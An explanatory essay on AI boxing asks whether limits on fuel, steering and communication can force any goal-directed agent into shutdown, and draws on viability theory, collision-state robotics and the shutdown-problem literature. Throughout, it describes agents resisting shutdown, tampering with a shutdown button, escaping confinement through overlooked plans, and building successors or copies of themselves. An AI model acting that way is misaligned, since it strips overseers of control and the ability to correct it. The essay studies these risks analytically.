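# Can a goal-directed AI be boxed in so that it must destroy itself?

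## The argument and the ideas it rests on

AI boxing, or containment, means isolating a powerful AI system from the outside world except for a narrow channel to the people who run it. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, report the usual hope that a boxed system will be harmless even if its goals are bad. A more ambitious version of the idea is that if people limit an AI's fuel, steering and communication tightly enough, every course open to it, or at least its best one, will end in its own destruction or shutdown, however clever it is.

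An AI might be steering a small uncrewed craft with a nearly empty tank, thrusters that can turn it only a little, and no radio. Someone claims, based on calculations, that the craft can only crash. On this view, a better pilot wouldn't help, because no way of using the remaining fuel and thrust leads to a landing. The claim also depends on the lack of a radio. With one, the AI could ask someone to retrieve the craft, and the fuel on board would no longer determine whether it had to crash.

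### Agents, plans and boxes

The AI in this argument is a goal-directed agent, a system of any design that predicts the results of its possible actions and picks those that score highest on its goal. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who did much to start this line of thought, gave a similar definition in a 2008 conference talk, later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He added that he didn't care whether the system used neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

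The goal can also be nearly anything. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on one island. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. A "clever" agent here is therefore one that is good at finding plans, whatever the plans are for.

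An agent's action set is everything it can do: fire the left thruster, close a valve, send a message. A plan is a sequence of actions, or a rule that gives an action for each situation ("if the left thruster sticks, burn the right one for longer"). A limit is a restriction on what the agent can do, which mathematicians would call a constraint, and the box is the whole set of limits that separates the agent from the rest of the world. Write $\Pi$ for the set of plans that the agent can carry out inside the box, and $U(\pi)$ for the score it expects from a plan $\pi$. Its choice is then

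$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} U(\pi)$$

or, in words: score every plan in the set and take the one at the top. (A real system would have to make do with searching part of the set.)

Suppose the craft's goal is to take as many photographs of the ground as possible. A safe landing followed by years of photography would score in the thousands, but no such plan is in $\Pi$, so the agent can't choose it. Among the plans in $\Pi$, a steep dive yields 25 photographs and a long shallow descent yields 40, so the agent chooses the shallow descent. This choice doesn't show a preference for destruction, because every available plan destroys the craft.

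The craft was in a dead-end state, meaning that every available plan ends in destruction or shutdown. Shutdown means that the agent stops running, whether by its own act, because it runs out of resources or because someone else decides to stop it. Self-destruction means that the agent's own actions bring about its end, whether or not it prefers that end. The photographing craft destroys itself in this sense, even though its only goal was to take pictures.

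### The five premises

Nobody seems to have published the argument in exactly this form, with fuel, steering and communication as the three limits, so the version below is a reconstruction.

1. The agent carries out the plan that scores highest among those it can carry out.
2. The limits on fuel, steering and communication fix which plans those are.
3. All of those plans, or at least the best of them, end in the agent's destruction or shutdown.
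4. The set of plans does not grow while the agent runs.
5. The designers' list of what the agent can do matches the real set.

Therefore the agent ends, whatever its goal and however clever it is.

The "or" in premise 3 joins two different claims. If all the plans end in destruction, how the agent chooses among them makes no difference. An agent that chose by tossing a coin would also crash, so the argument doesn't need premise 1 or the goal. If only the best plan ends in destruction, the outcome depends on the goal. Suppose the craft could also come to rest in a soft field, intact but with its camera buried, after taking 10 photographs. An agent that scores plans by the number of photographs would still choose the plan that yields 40 and ends in a crash. An agent whose goal is to keep its on-board clock ticking would choose the field and survive. The conclusion therefore holds "whatever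 its goal" only if all the plans end in destruction. Anyone defending that conclusion has to show that the agent has no plan it would survive.

The claim "however clever it is" depends almost entirely on premise 5. Greater intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, improves the agent's search through $\Pi$ but adds nothing to $\Pi$ itself. That would be a good reason to think that cleverness cannot help if the designers had $\Pi$ to work from. But they have only a list that they wrote, and an agent that searches better than they do may find plans in $\Pi$ that are missing from the list. Omohundro had this sort of problem in mind when he predicted that an intelligent system would treat software barriers against self-modification as "problems to solve".

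How much premise 4 adds depends on what counts as a plan. If a plan is a rule for the agent's entire future, then "find more fuel, then land" was in the set from the start whenever the agent could do it. If the designer overlooked it, the list was wrong and premise 5 fails. Premise 4 then covers only outside changes, such as a stranger refueling the craft or an operator loosening a limit halfway through the flight.

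### Three claims that sound alike

Three claims are easy to confuse: that no plan lets the agent survive, that the agent prefers a plan that ends it, and that others shut the agent down and it cannot stop them. All three end with the agent no longer running, but they need different premises, and evidence for one may not support another.

The claim that every available plan ends in destruction or shutdown is about the box. It can be written $\Pi \subseteq D$, where $\Pi$ is the set of available plans and $D$ is the set of plans with either outcome. It needs premises 2, 4 and 5, and premise 3 in its "all" form. It does not need premise 1, and it would hold even if an inanimate object were at the craft's controls.

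Whether an agent prefers to end depends on both the agent and the box. The claim here is only that $\pi^* \in D$, meaning that the top-scoring plan ends the agent, even if it could survive under lower-scoring plans. This requires premise 1 and the weaker form of premise 3. It also requires premises 2, 4 and 5, since a single overlooked plan with a higher score would change the choice. The goal must also be specified in some detail. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a mathematical study of idealised learning agents, shows that even the sign of the rewards can matter, since those agents seek death if their rewards are negative and avoid it if they are positive. This makes sense if death in effect counts as zero reward, which is better than any run of negative rewards and worse than any run of positive ones.

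*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the same comparison in a small model. A robot can act, which has a value of $U_a$, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0. If it knows $U_a$ and has only those two options, the best it can get is $\max\{U_a, 0\}$, and it switches itself off only when $U_a \le 0$.

The claim that the agent cannot stop others from shutting it down requires that no plan in $\Pi$ block the shutdown, which again takes premises 2, 4 and 5. Premise 3 must become conditional, so that every plan ends in shutdown *if* the operators decide on it. The operators must also notice that something is wrong, make a decision and act in time, and none of the five premises covers this. Premise 1 is unnecessary as long as the agent has no way to resist. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sort a robot's actions into those that prevent a human from switching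 it off, those that allow it, and those by which the robot switches itself off. In their terms, "it cannot stop them" means that no preventing action exists, whereas a preference for ending means that the robot picks a plan that ends it when other plans are available.

Obeying a shutdown instruction is also different from shutting down. *Human Control* (2023), a formal treatment of the shutdown problem, uses one variable for the agent's decision to obey an instruction and another for whether the system, together with any subagents, has shut down. An agent might disobey but stop anyway because somebody cut the power. It might also obey by halting its own program while a process it started keeps running.

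### The reason to stay running

The fatal box is attractive because people worry that an AI would resist being switched off. An AI could have a reason to resist even if it had no feelings about death. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) listed self-protection among the "drives" of advanced AI systems, by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His standard example is a chess robot, which can't play chess while it is off and so would score any action that lets people turn it off as a very poor move. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reported that very smart adults still disputed this logic, although his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends.

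In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, written for Scientific American in 2016, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only task is to fetch a cup of coffee. The robot would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) starts from the same idea. Conitzer expects AI systems to act pre-emptively to preserve themselves given more or less any definite objective.

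Bostrom's version is the most careful of these about conditions. If an agent has a final goal (one it pursues for its own sake) that extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios it can make the goal more likely to be achieved by surviving to act later. That gives it an instrumental reason to survive. Bostrom claims only that agents would care about survival "to some degree", under a fairly wide range of conditions. *You can't get the coffee if you're dead*, an entry on Russell's slogan, adds that the agent must understand its situation well enough to see that it can't get the coffee if it is switched off. The entry also says that the slogan describes what happens by default, when nobody has taken measures to prevent it.

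The next step, from "survival would be useful" to "the agent will pursue survival", is disputed. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that Bostrom's statement of the thesis conflates the two. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He mainly disputes the prediction that AI systems will seek power on a catastrophic scale, but the same gap exists for self-preservation. Premise 1 closes the gap by stipulation. If everything the agent cares about goes into one score, it will protect itself exactly when the top-scoring plan includes doing so. Whether real AI systems are like that is an open question, and Thorstad notes that many arguments in this area assume they are. The claim that no plan survives doesn't use premise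 1, so in that one respect it is more secure than the worry it answers.

Bostrom's reason for an agent to survive depends on the agent having something useful to do later and a plan that gets it there. A boxed-in agent is in a dead-end state, where no plan lets it survive past a certain point. It still has a reason to survive, and may well choose later destruction over earlier destruction, but no available plan avoids destruction altogether. Boxing the AI in this way doesn't require anyone to discover its goals or teach it better ones.

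That last part would avoid a lot of work, if it is true. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to a longer 2011 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, separates capability control, which restricts what an AI can do, from motivational control, which shapes what it is trying to do. The paper argues that libertarians, communists, Kantians and utilitarians would each want different values in an autonomous AI before calling it safe, but could all agree that a safe question-answering AI is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. A fatal box would need even less agreement, since it sets no requirements for the answers. But its safety would depend entirely on knowing exactly what the agent can do.

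### Where the boxing idea came from

The idea of controlling a machine by cutting its power is older than most AI research. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing imagined keeping intelligent machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though he didn't find the idea very comforting. In the terms used above, Turing was describing others shutting the agent down.

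Vinge discusses confinement in the modern sense in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and credits the idea to the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. According to Vinge, Drexler accepted that superhuman machines were coming and were a threat, but argued that rules or physical confinement would still let people examine and use their results safely. Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical", because even a limited data link would eventually be enough for a sufficiently fast mind to escape. Russell wrote in 2016 that some researchers wanted to seal machines behind a kind of firewall and only ask them questions, but that nobody had yet invented a firewall that was secure even against ordinary humans. Both objections challenge premises 4 and 5, since both men expect the machine to have more options than its keepers think.

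*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes keeping an AI in a box, perhaps a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), with no manipulators and ideally little or no control over anything with moving parts. Its keepers might limit its output to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". They might also bury the installation in a concrete bunker and pack high explosives around the cage for a willing gatekeeper to set off. Like the fatal box, this proposal limits the AI's steering and communication and provides for its destruction. But the Oracle AI is meant to keep working so that people can consult it, and a gatekeeper decides whether to destroy it. The fatal box runs down the agent's fuel until the agent's own plans lead it to destroy itself, an idea with no obvious precedent.

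## When no available plan survives

The claim that an agent has no plan it would survive is a claim about one situation at a time. Write $s$ for the agent's state, meaning everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. For a craft, that is its position, its velocity and the fuel in its tank. Let $F$ (for "finished") be the set of states in which the agent is wrecked or no longer running, and assume for now that nothing ever leaves $F$. Then $s$ is a dead-end state if

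$$\text{for every plan } \pi \in \Pi(s) \text{ there is a time } t \text{ at which } s_\pi(t) \in F$$

where $\Pi(s)$ is the set of plans available from $s$, and $s_\pi(t)$ is the state at time $t$ if the agent follows plan $\pi$. The time can differ from plan to plan, so an agent in a dead-end state may still have a good deal of choice about when and how it ends.

### The same idea in three fields

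Viability theory is the mathematics of systems that have to stay within limits, such as a fishery that mustn't collapse. In *Viability and Capturability*, Aubin (2011) defines the viability kernel of a set $K$ of acceptable states as the states in $K$ from which at least one possible course of events stays in $K$ forever. Every course of events that starts in the rest of $K$, which Henri Poincaré called the "shadow", leaves $K$ in finite time. If $K$ is the set of states in which the agent is still running, the shadow is the set of dead-end states.

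In *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, Aubin (1999) also defines a set $K$ with no kernel as a repeller, meaning that every solution that starts in $K$ leaves it in finite time. The strongest form of fatal box would be a repeller, since an agent could not survive from any state inside it.

In robotics, Fraichard and Asama introduced the idea in *Inevitable collision states*. A robot is in such a state if it will eventually hit an obstacle whatever path it takes from there. The definition accounts for how the robot and the obstacles move, and its purpose is to keep robots out of these states. LaValle gives a simple example in *The region of inevitable collision*, where a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h is 2 m from a large wall and will hit it however it brakes or turns.

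LaValle also describes a car that has driven into a dead-end alley and can't reverse out. It will crash if it keeps moving, but it can stop, so it is trapped rather than doomed and falls outside his definition. For systems that can stay where they are (he calls them driftless), the only doomed states are the ones already in collision.

Limits on steering and communication may trap an agent without ending it, because the agent can sit still and keep running. A fatal box also needs something that will end the agent even if it does nothing, such as momentum, a fall or a draining battery. A computer that draws at least 50 watts from a 500 watt-hour battery will stop within ten hours, whatever it computes, unless it is recharged or plugged into the wall.

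The third version comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) wanted to help learners that waste enormous amounts of training in hopeless regions. They define a dead end as a state from which all trajectories reach an undesired terminal state with probability 1 in a finite number of steps. "Undesired" means that the terminal state rules out the maximum reward, so a dead end need not involve destruction. They also point out that a dead end may lie far before the terminal state, and that the learner may get no signal when it enters one.

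### Finding dead ends on a grid

On a small grid, the dead-end states can be found by hand. Suppose a craft moves along a line toward a wall. Its state is its distance from the wall, in cells, and its speed, in cells per step. At each step it either brakes, which lowers its speed by 1, or coasts. It then moves forward by its new speed. At speed 0 it can stay where it is forever. If its distance falls to 0 or below, it has hit the wall.

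The procedure works backward from the wreck:

1. Mark every state in which the craft has hit the wall.
2. Mark every other state from which all the available actions lead to marked states.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing.

In the table below, each number is the round of step 2 that marks the state, and a dash means the state stays unmarked.

| Speed | Distance 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
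|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | – |

Suppose the craft is moving at speed 4. At distance 3, braking lowers its speed to 3 and moves it 3 cells, into the wall. Coasting also takes it into the wall, so the procedure marks this state in round 1. At distance 5, braking leaves the craft at distance 2 with speed 3, and coasting leaves it at distance 1 with speed 4. Both of those states were marked in round 1, so distance 5 is marked in round 2. At distance 6, braking leads to distance 3 at speed 3, which was marked in round 2, and coasting leads to distance 2 at speed 4, which was already marked, so distance 6 is marked in round 3. At distance 7, the craft can brake to distance 4 at speed 3, which is never marked. Round 4 adds no new states, so the procedure stops.

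From any unmarked state, the craft can avoid the wall forever, because at least one action leads to another unmarked state. If a state is marked with the number $k$, even the best plan hits the wall within $k$ steps. Braking all the way from speed $v$ covers $v(v-1)/2$ cells, so the doomed region grows roughly with the square of the speed. LaValle finds the same quadratic growth for smooth motion, where the minimum stopping distance is $v^2/2$ if maximum braking gives one unit of deceleration.

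Aubin credits Patrick Saint-Pierre with an algorithm that computes viability kernels by manipulating whole sets in this way. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) has a version that starts with every state-action pair that avoids immediate failure, then repeatedly removes those that lead outside the surviving set. What remains is the kernel, and the removed pairs include the dead ends.

Fuel adds a third number to each state. If slowing by 1 uses one unit of fuel, a craft with speed 3 and two units of fuel can slow to speed 1 but never stop. It can't steer around the wall on this line, so it will hit it from any distance. The procedure marks all these states too, though the more distant ones take more rounds.

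Chance takes a little more machinery. In their version for hospital patients, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, assign a reward of −1 to entering a bad terminal state and 0 to everything else, with no discount for delay. The value of a state is then minus the lowest probability of disaster that any plan can achieve:

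$$V(s) = -\min_{\pi} \Pr(\text{bad end} \mid s, \pi)$$

They prove that this value is exactly −1 for dead ends and for no other non-terminal state. If one plan gives a craft a 1-in-1,000 chance that a jammed thruster will free itself in time, the value is −0.999, so the craft is in grave danger but not in a dead-end state.

Values estimated from real data don't come out at exactly −1, so Fatemi and colleagues used cutoffs to decide which ones to count as dead ends. In a toy grid world, they had found that a cutoff of −0.7 classified most states correctly. They then trained neural networks on the intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They concluded that dead ends do occur in the records, and that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients had reduced the patients' chances of survival. These results are useful for warning a doctor,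 but they are much weaker than a proof that nothing would have helped, because the records cover only the treatments that doctors gave.

### A craft and a wall

A more realistic craft can steer. Suppose it is 1,000 m from a wall and heading straight for the middle at 100 m/s. The wall extends 300 m to each side and is too tall to fly over. There is no gravity or air. The engine can push in any direction at up to 4 m/s², and the fuel allows a total speed change of 60 m/s, which the craft can divide up however it likes.

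It can't stop. Stopping from 100 m/s at 4 m/s² takes $100^2/(2 \times 4) = 1{,}250$ m, which is 250 m more than it has. Stopping would also take 100 m/s of speed change, and the tank holds only enough fuel for 60 m/s.

It can't go around, either. If it thrusts purely sideways, it reaches the wall after 10 seconds and has moved $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 10^2 = 200$ m to the side. A little braking helps by buying time. If the engine points at an angle $\theta$ away from straight backward, the craft reaches the wall at the time $T$ that satisfies

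$$100T - 2T^2\cos\theta = 1000$$

and by then it has moved $2T^2\sin\theta$ to the side. The best angle is about 64°, which gives 11.1 seconds and a shift of about 220 m. Changing direction partway doesn't improve on this, because a push at any moment, backward or sideways, counts in proportion to the time remaining. The craft needs 300 m, so it must hit the wall.

This craft is doomed because its engine is too weak. The best plan burns only about 44 of the 60 m/s before impact, so more fuel wouldn't help. With an engine capable of 10 m/s², the craft would need only 500 m to stop, so it would have enough room but not enough fuel. It could instead survive by burning sideways for six seconds, which would use the whole tank, move it 180 m and leave it drifting sideways at 60 m/s. In four more seconds it would drift another 240 m and pass the wall 420 m from the middle.

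Trying other combinations shows how the two limits interact:

| Engine (m/s²) | Fuel (m/s) | Can it stop in time? | Largest sideways shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | No | 220 m | Hits |
| 4 | Unlimited | No | 220 m | Hits |
| 10 | 60 | No | 525 m, with some braking | Survives |
| 10 | 30 | No | 267 m | Hits |
| 10 | Unlimited | Yes | Not needed | Survives |
| Unlimited | 30 | No | 314 m | Survives |

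The craft with a 10 m/s² engine and 30 m/s of fuel is the most interesting one for the boxing argument. It could stop if it had plenty of fuel, or just get past the edge if its engine were strong enough to burn the fuel it has all at once. It has neither, so it hits. Neither limit is fatal alone, but they are fatal together, so designers have to compute with all the limits at once instead of checking each separately.

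The original craft was already in a dead-end state when it reached 1,000 m. By the same arithmetic, its last chance came at about 1,140 m, some 1.4 seconds earlier. Its instruments would have read much the same just before and just after that point.

All of this assumes that nobody else gets involved. With a radio, the craft could call a tug, which could get it past the edge by adding a little over 1 m/s² of acceleration for the whole approach. Or the wall's owners could slide the wall a little over 80 m to one side. Either would have to happen within about a dozen seconds, so the craft would probably have to call much earlier.

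### Why a better planner finds nothing

If a much better planner takes over the craft at 1,000 m, the largest possible shift is still 220 m, because that figure is the maximum over all plans. Nobody has to predict what a superhuman intellect would think of, as long as its plan is a way of using this engine and this fuel.

Planning still affects the time and speed of the impact. Braking as hard as possible delays the impact from 10 seconds to 13.8 and reduces its speed to about 45 m/s. An agent that valued its last few seconds would choose to brake. If some plan offers even a 1-in-1,000 chance of survival, planning matters for survival again, because a good planner may find that plan when a bad one misses it.

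Intelligence also matters a lot before the point of no return. At 1,150 m, a good pilot would survive and a mediocre one would not. Roboticists compute these regions so that robots can stay out of them, and a capable agent that scores survival highly could do the same. If only some states in the box were dead ends, such an agent would steer around them. To force its destruction, the designers have to start it in a dead-end state, or in a box where every state is one.

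### What the result depends on

The calculation for the craft applies only to a craft with that engine and that fuel. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) has a similar result about a lake and the farms beside it. From some starting points, even the most severe control can't prevent either the lake from becoming eutrophic (overloaded with nutrients) or the farming from becoming unsustainable. The paper limits this result to one set of parameters, one range of controls and one definition of acceptable. With a different range of controls, some of those lakes might be recoverable.

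Whether a model treats time as continuous or as a series of steps can matter as much as its numbers. Aubin's example is the logistic equation, a standard model of population growth, in which $x$ is the population as a share of the maximum. In the continuous version, $x' = rx(1-x)$, a population that starts between 0 and 1 stays there forever. The step-by-step version is $x_{n+1} = rx_n(1-x_n)$. With $r = 5$, it takes a population of 0.5 to 1.25, which is above the maximum. For any $r$ above 4, the starting points that stay between 0 and 1 forever are no longer the whole interval but a Cantor set, a scattering of points that contains no interval. Someone who used the step-by-step model for a continuous system would therefore find dead ends almost everywhere, even though the system has none.

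The calculation must also cover every action. Some earlier methods for finding inevitable collisions tried only a sample of the possible controls. Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014) set out to avoid this limitation in *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis* by working with whole sets of reachable states. A sample that misses every escape makes a collision look inevitable when it isn't. For example, the craft with the 10 m/s² engine and 60 m/s of fuel would have looked doomed if the sample had included only braking. An action that the designers never thought of can cause the same error, and no method of searching their list will find it.

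A finite time horizon can be enough to show that a system is boxed in. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) describes a "viability kernel until time $k$", which always contains the true kernel. From any state outside it, every plan fails within $k$ steps, so the state is a real dead end. By contrast, Aubin notes that simulation can't confirm that a system will stay within bounds forever, because a computer simulates only a finite number of steps, and *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that guaranteeing safe motion forever is impossible in general. Every plan for the original craft ends within 14 seconds, so the analysis only has to cover that period.

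A slow box loses much of this advantage. The fuel-starved craft on the grid, drifting at speed 1 toward a wall 1,000 cells away, is in a dead-end state for about 1,000 steps, and the world outside has to stay as the model describes it throughout.

That is a lot to ask if there are people outside. Robotics has the same difficulty with moving obstacles. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) points out that other moving agents can cause a collision even if the robot does everything it can to prevent one. A robot can also stop where an oncoming vehicle can no longer avoid it. Whether a collision is avoidable thus depends partly on what others can do and choose to do. In the boxing case, the worry is that others might help the machine by sending the tug, refilling the tank or recharging the battery. The assumption that nothing leaves $F$ looks weakest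 for a flat battery, since anyone who plugs the machine back in undoes the shutdown.

### Larger and less certain systems

For continuous motion, engineers often use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which assigns each state a number instead of the mark used in the grid method. For the craft, the number could be the margin by which its best plan clears the edge of the wall. That margin is about −80 m with the weak engine and 60 m/s of fuel, and +225 m with the strong engine and the same fuel. The states with negative numbers make up the backward reachable tube. For systems that stray forces may act on, *ConDR* (2026) defines the tube as the states from which the worst possible disturbance could force the system into an unsafe set within a given time.

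The main obstacle is the size of the grid. Describing the state of the craft that moves in a plane takes five numbers: two for position, two for velocity and one for fuel. With 100 values for each, the grid has $100^5$, or ten billion, cells. A craft that moves in three dimensions and can rotate needs 13 numbers, which makes $10^{26}$ cells. Aubin says that the tables become very large above four or five dimensions. LaValle wrote that there was no practical way to determine accurately whether a state lay in the region of inevitable collision, and that planning software therefore didn't do so.

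Researchers have since made progress by dropping the grid. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) builds on DeepReach, a 2021 method that trains a neural network to approximate the number for any state. It extends the method to systems where no neat formula solves the contest between control and disturbance, by solving it numerically during training. In *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems*, Thorup, Castelletto and colleagues (2026) apply a learned approximation to spacecraft docking, where the craft must reach one small region without hitting what surrounds it. They found that learning methods work poorly when success and failure lie so close together, so they used examples from a conventional planner to stabilize the training.

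*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) trains its network backward from the final moment, one time window after another, much as the grid method does. The resulting system kept a physical model car from colliding in real time, using inputs with more than 16,000 dimensions. That is a large advance on the grid method's four or five, but the 16,000 numbers describe what the car senses, and the network's output is still an estimate. A good estimate is enough to make a car brake earlier, but not to establish that every available plan fails.

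These methods also tend to err in the wrong direction for a fatal box. An engineer protecting a craft would rather mistake a survivable state for a doomed one than the reverse. *ConDR* therefore trains its network to overestimate the unsafe set and allows for a limited mismatch between the model and the real system. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) likewise assumes that a controller must withstand the worst disturbances. The designer of a fatal box needs the opposite bias, because each survivable state wrongly labeled as doomed is a possible way out.

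Suppose the craft's engine can slow it at 5.5 m/s², it has plenty of fuel, and stray forces can accelerate it by up to 1 m/s² in any direction. Without stray forces, it can stop in 909 m, with 91 m to spare. If the stray forces always oppose the engine, the craft slows at only 4.5 m/s² and hits the wall, so a worst-case calculation puts it in the backward reachable tube. But the wall destroys the craft only if the stray forces happen to oppose the engine strongly enough, and a fatal box has to work even when every stray force helps the agent. Aubin calls the set that meets this standard the absorption basin. It contains the states from which *all* courses of events, whatever the controls and disturbances, reach the target in finite time. Here the target is the agent's destruction or shutdown.

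## When ending itself is the agent's best plan

The reachability calculation covers only what an agent in the absorption basin can do. The agent could work out that it is doomed and switch itself off early, but the calculation doesn't show whether it would.

Suppose a craft has enough fuel to run for only ten more steps. It could stop at once, work until the fuel is gone, or use some of the fuel to set up something that pursues its goal afterwards. The craft ends under every plan, and its goal determines which plan scores highest.

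Some goals give an agent no more reason to stop than to continue. If the craft's only goal is to land safely, and it can't land, every plan scores 0. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's case for convergent goals needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and the doomed lander is a good example of why. If promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved, running for another minute doesn't promote the lander's goal, because the chance of landing stays at zero. A craft whose goal is to collect photographs would still get more of them by running for another minute.

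### Adding up the steps

Let $r$ be the reward for each step the craft runs, and let $n$ be the number of steps before it stops, from 0 to 10. If it receives nothing after stopping, its score is

$$U(n) = rn$$

With a reward of +1 per step, the agent's best plan is to run all ten steps and score 10. With a reward of −1 per step in the same box, its best plan is to stop at once and score 0, because running until the fuel is gone would score −10.

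Adding 2 to the reward for every step turns the second craft into the first. Adding a constant to every reward usually changes nothing, but it matters here because the craft chooses how long to run. A plan of $n$ steps gains $2n$, so longer plans gain more. If the craft had to run for exactly ten steps, every plan would gain 20 and their order would stay the same.

The change has this effect only because stopping still counts as zero. If the designers instead add 2 to the score of all ten time slots, including those after the craft has stopped, a plan that runs for $n$ steps scores $n + 2(10 - n) = 20 - n$, and stopping at once is still best.

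| Reward | Stop at once | Stop after 5 steps | Run all 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 per step | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| −1 per step | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| −1 per step, plus 2 for each step it runs | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| −1 per step, plus 2 for each of the ten slots | 20 | 15 | 10 |

Real tasks mix costs and gains, and in some of them a tighter fuel limit can make stopping at once the agent's best plan. Suppose the craft needs four steps to reach a site, at −1 each, and then earns +2 for each step it works there. With fuel for ten steps, the whole trip scores $-4 + 12 = 8$, so the craft goes. With fuel for five, the best it can do by going is $-4 + 2 = -2$, so it chooses to stop at once, before its fuel runs out.

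That is a real case of an agent choosing to end because of a limit on its fuel, but it depends on the agent losing reward while it runs. If the craft could idle at a reward of 0 per step, idling would score the same as stopping, and the craft would have no reason to prefer either. The same is true of the craft that loses 1 for each step it runs, if somebody gives it a way to idle without losing reward. It prefers to avoid steps that lose reward, which isn't the same as preferring destruction.

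A doomed agent may also resist ending *early*. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can affect whether somebody presses its shutdown button. The agent can try to prevent the press, leave the button alone or try to get it pressed. Suppose these choices make the chance of a press 10%, 50% and 90%, and a press stops the agent at once. If the agent has fuel for ten steps and scores +1 per step, the choices have expected values of 9, 5 and 1, so it tries to prevent the press. If it scores −1 per step, the values are −9, −5 and −1, so it tries to get the button pressed.

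Thornley proves the general version under six assumptions, most of which are standard requirements for consistent preferences and planning ahead. So operators who expect the fuel to run out after ten steps may still meet resistance if they try to stop the craft after three.

Thornley's least standard assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad objects that an agent that cared about people's wishes would care about ignoring a request to shut down. An urgent request could also change the agent's beliefs, because it is evidence that continuing will turn out badly. It could lower the reward that the craft expects from the remaining steps, perhaps to below zero.

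### What Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove

Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter study the sign of the reward much more generally in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They work with AIXI, an ideal agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run exactly. AIXI assigns probabilities to everything it might perceive next, and these may add up to less than 1. The paper treats the shortfall as the agent's estimated chance of dying at that step, since a dead agent perceives nothing. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, that chance is 10%.

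They then prove that an agent that maximizes reward will act exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0, even though nobody has programmed that reward into the agent.

Their theorems on avoiding and seeking death use this zero and apply to a version of the agent that already knows its environment. This agent avoids certain, immediate death if its rewards are never negative and some action has a value above zero. It seeks such a death if its rewards are always negative and a fatal action is available. In standard models without the shortfall, shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] would not change the agent's behavior.

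Under the theorem for non-negative rewards, an agent in a dead-end state has a reason to delay its death. It may refuse an action that kills it immediately and choose one that lets it collect rewards for ten more steps before it dies. The theorem does not cover states in which every action has a value of zero, such as a state where every action kills the agent immediately. The paper leaves these cases out because the agent has no interesting decision to make.

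Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a "tripwire" against runaway self-improvement. An agent built to seek death would destroy itself once it was competent enough, and nobody would have to specify or enforce a trigger condition. They also warn that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) adds that such an agent would be fairly safe but not very useful, because it would shut itself down instead of doing its work.

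The paper's other main result is about the agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent initially thinks it is equally likely to be in a safe world or in an otherwise identical world where it has a 10% chance of dying at each step. An agent in the risky world survives 20 steps with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, so an agent still running after 20 steps should put the chance that its world is risky at about 11%. It may be wrong, but only its own death would be evidence for the risky world, and it can't learn from that.

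Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero along the path it actually follows, even if the environment is risky. But AIXI doesn't necessarily conclude that it is immortal. If it never steps off a cliff, it learns nothing about what the fall would do, and may go on believing that it would die.

A negatively rewarded agent can choose a fatal action only if it knows which actions are fatal, and it can learn from experience only about actions it has survived. This is a problem for any fatal box that relies on the agent to recognize its situation, and it is worst when death comes without warning. But an agent that can see a wall and calculate its own path should be able to predict a crash it has never experienced.

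### What the agent leaves behind

In Bostrom's argument, survival is only a means to the agent's goal, so another means may serve that goal just as well. Omohundro predicted that his chess robot would also try to make copies of itself on other machines. For an agent that can't survive, making a successor may be by far the best use of its remaining fuel.

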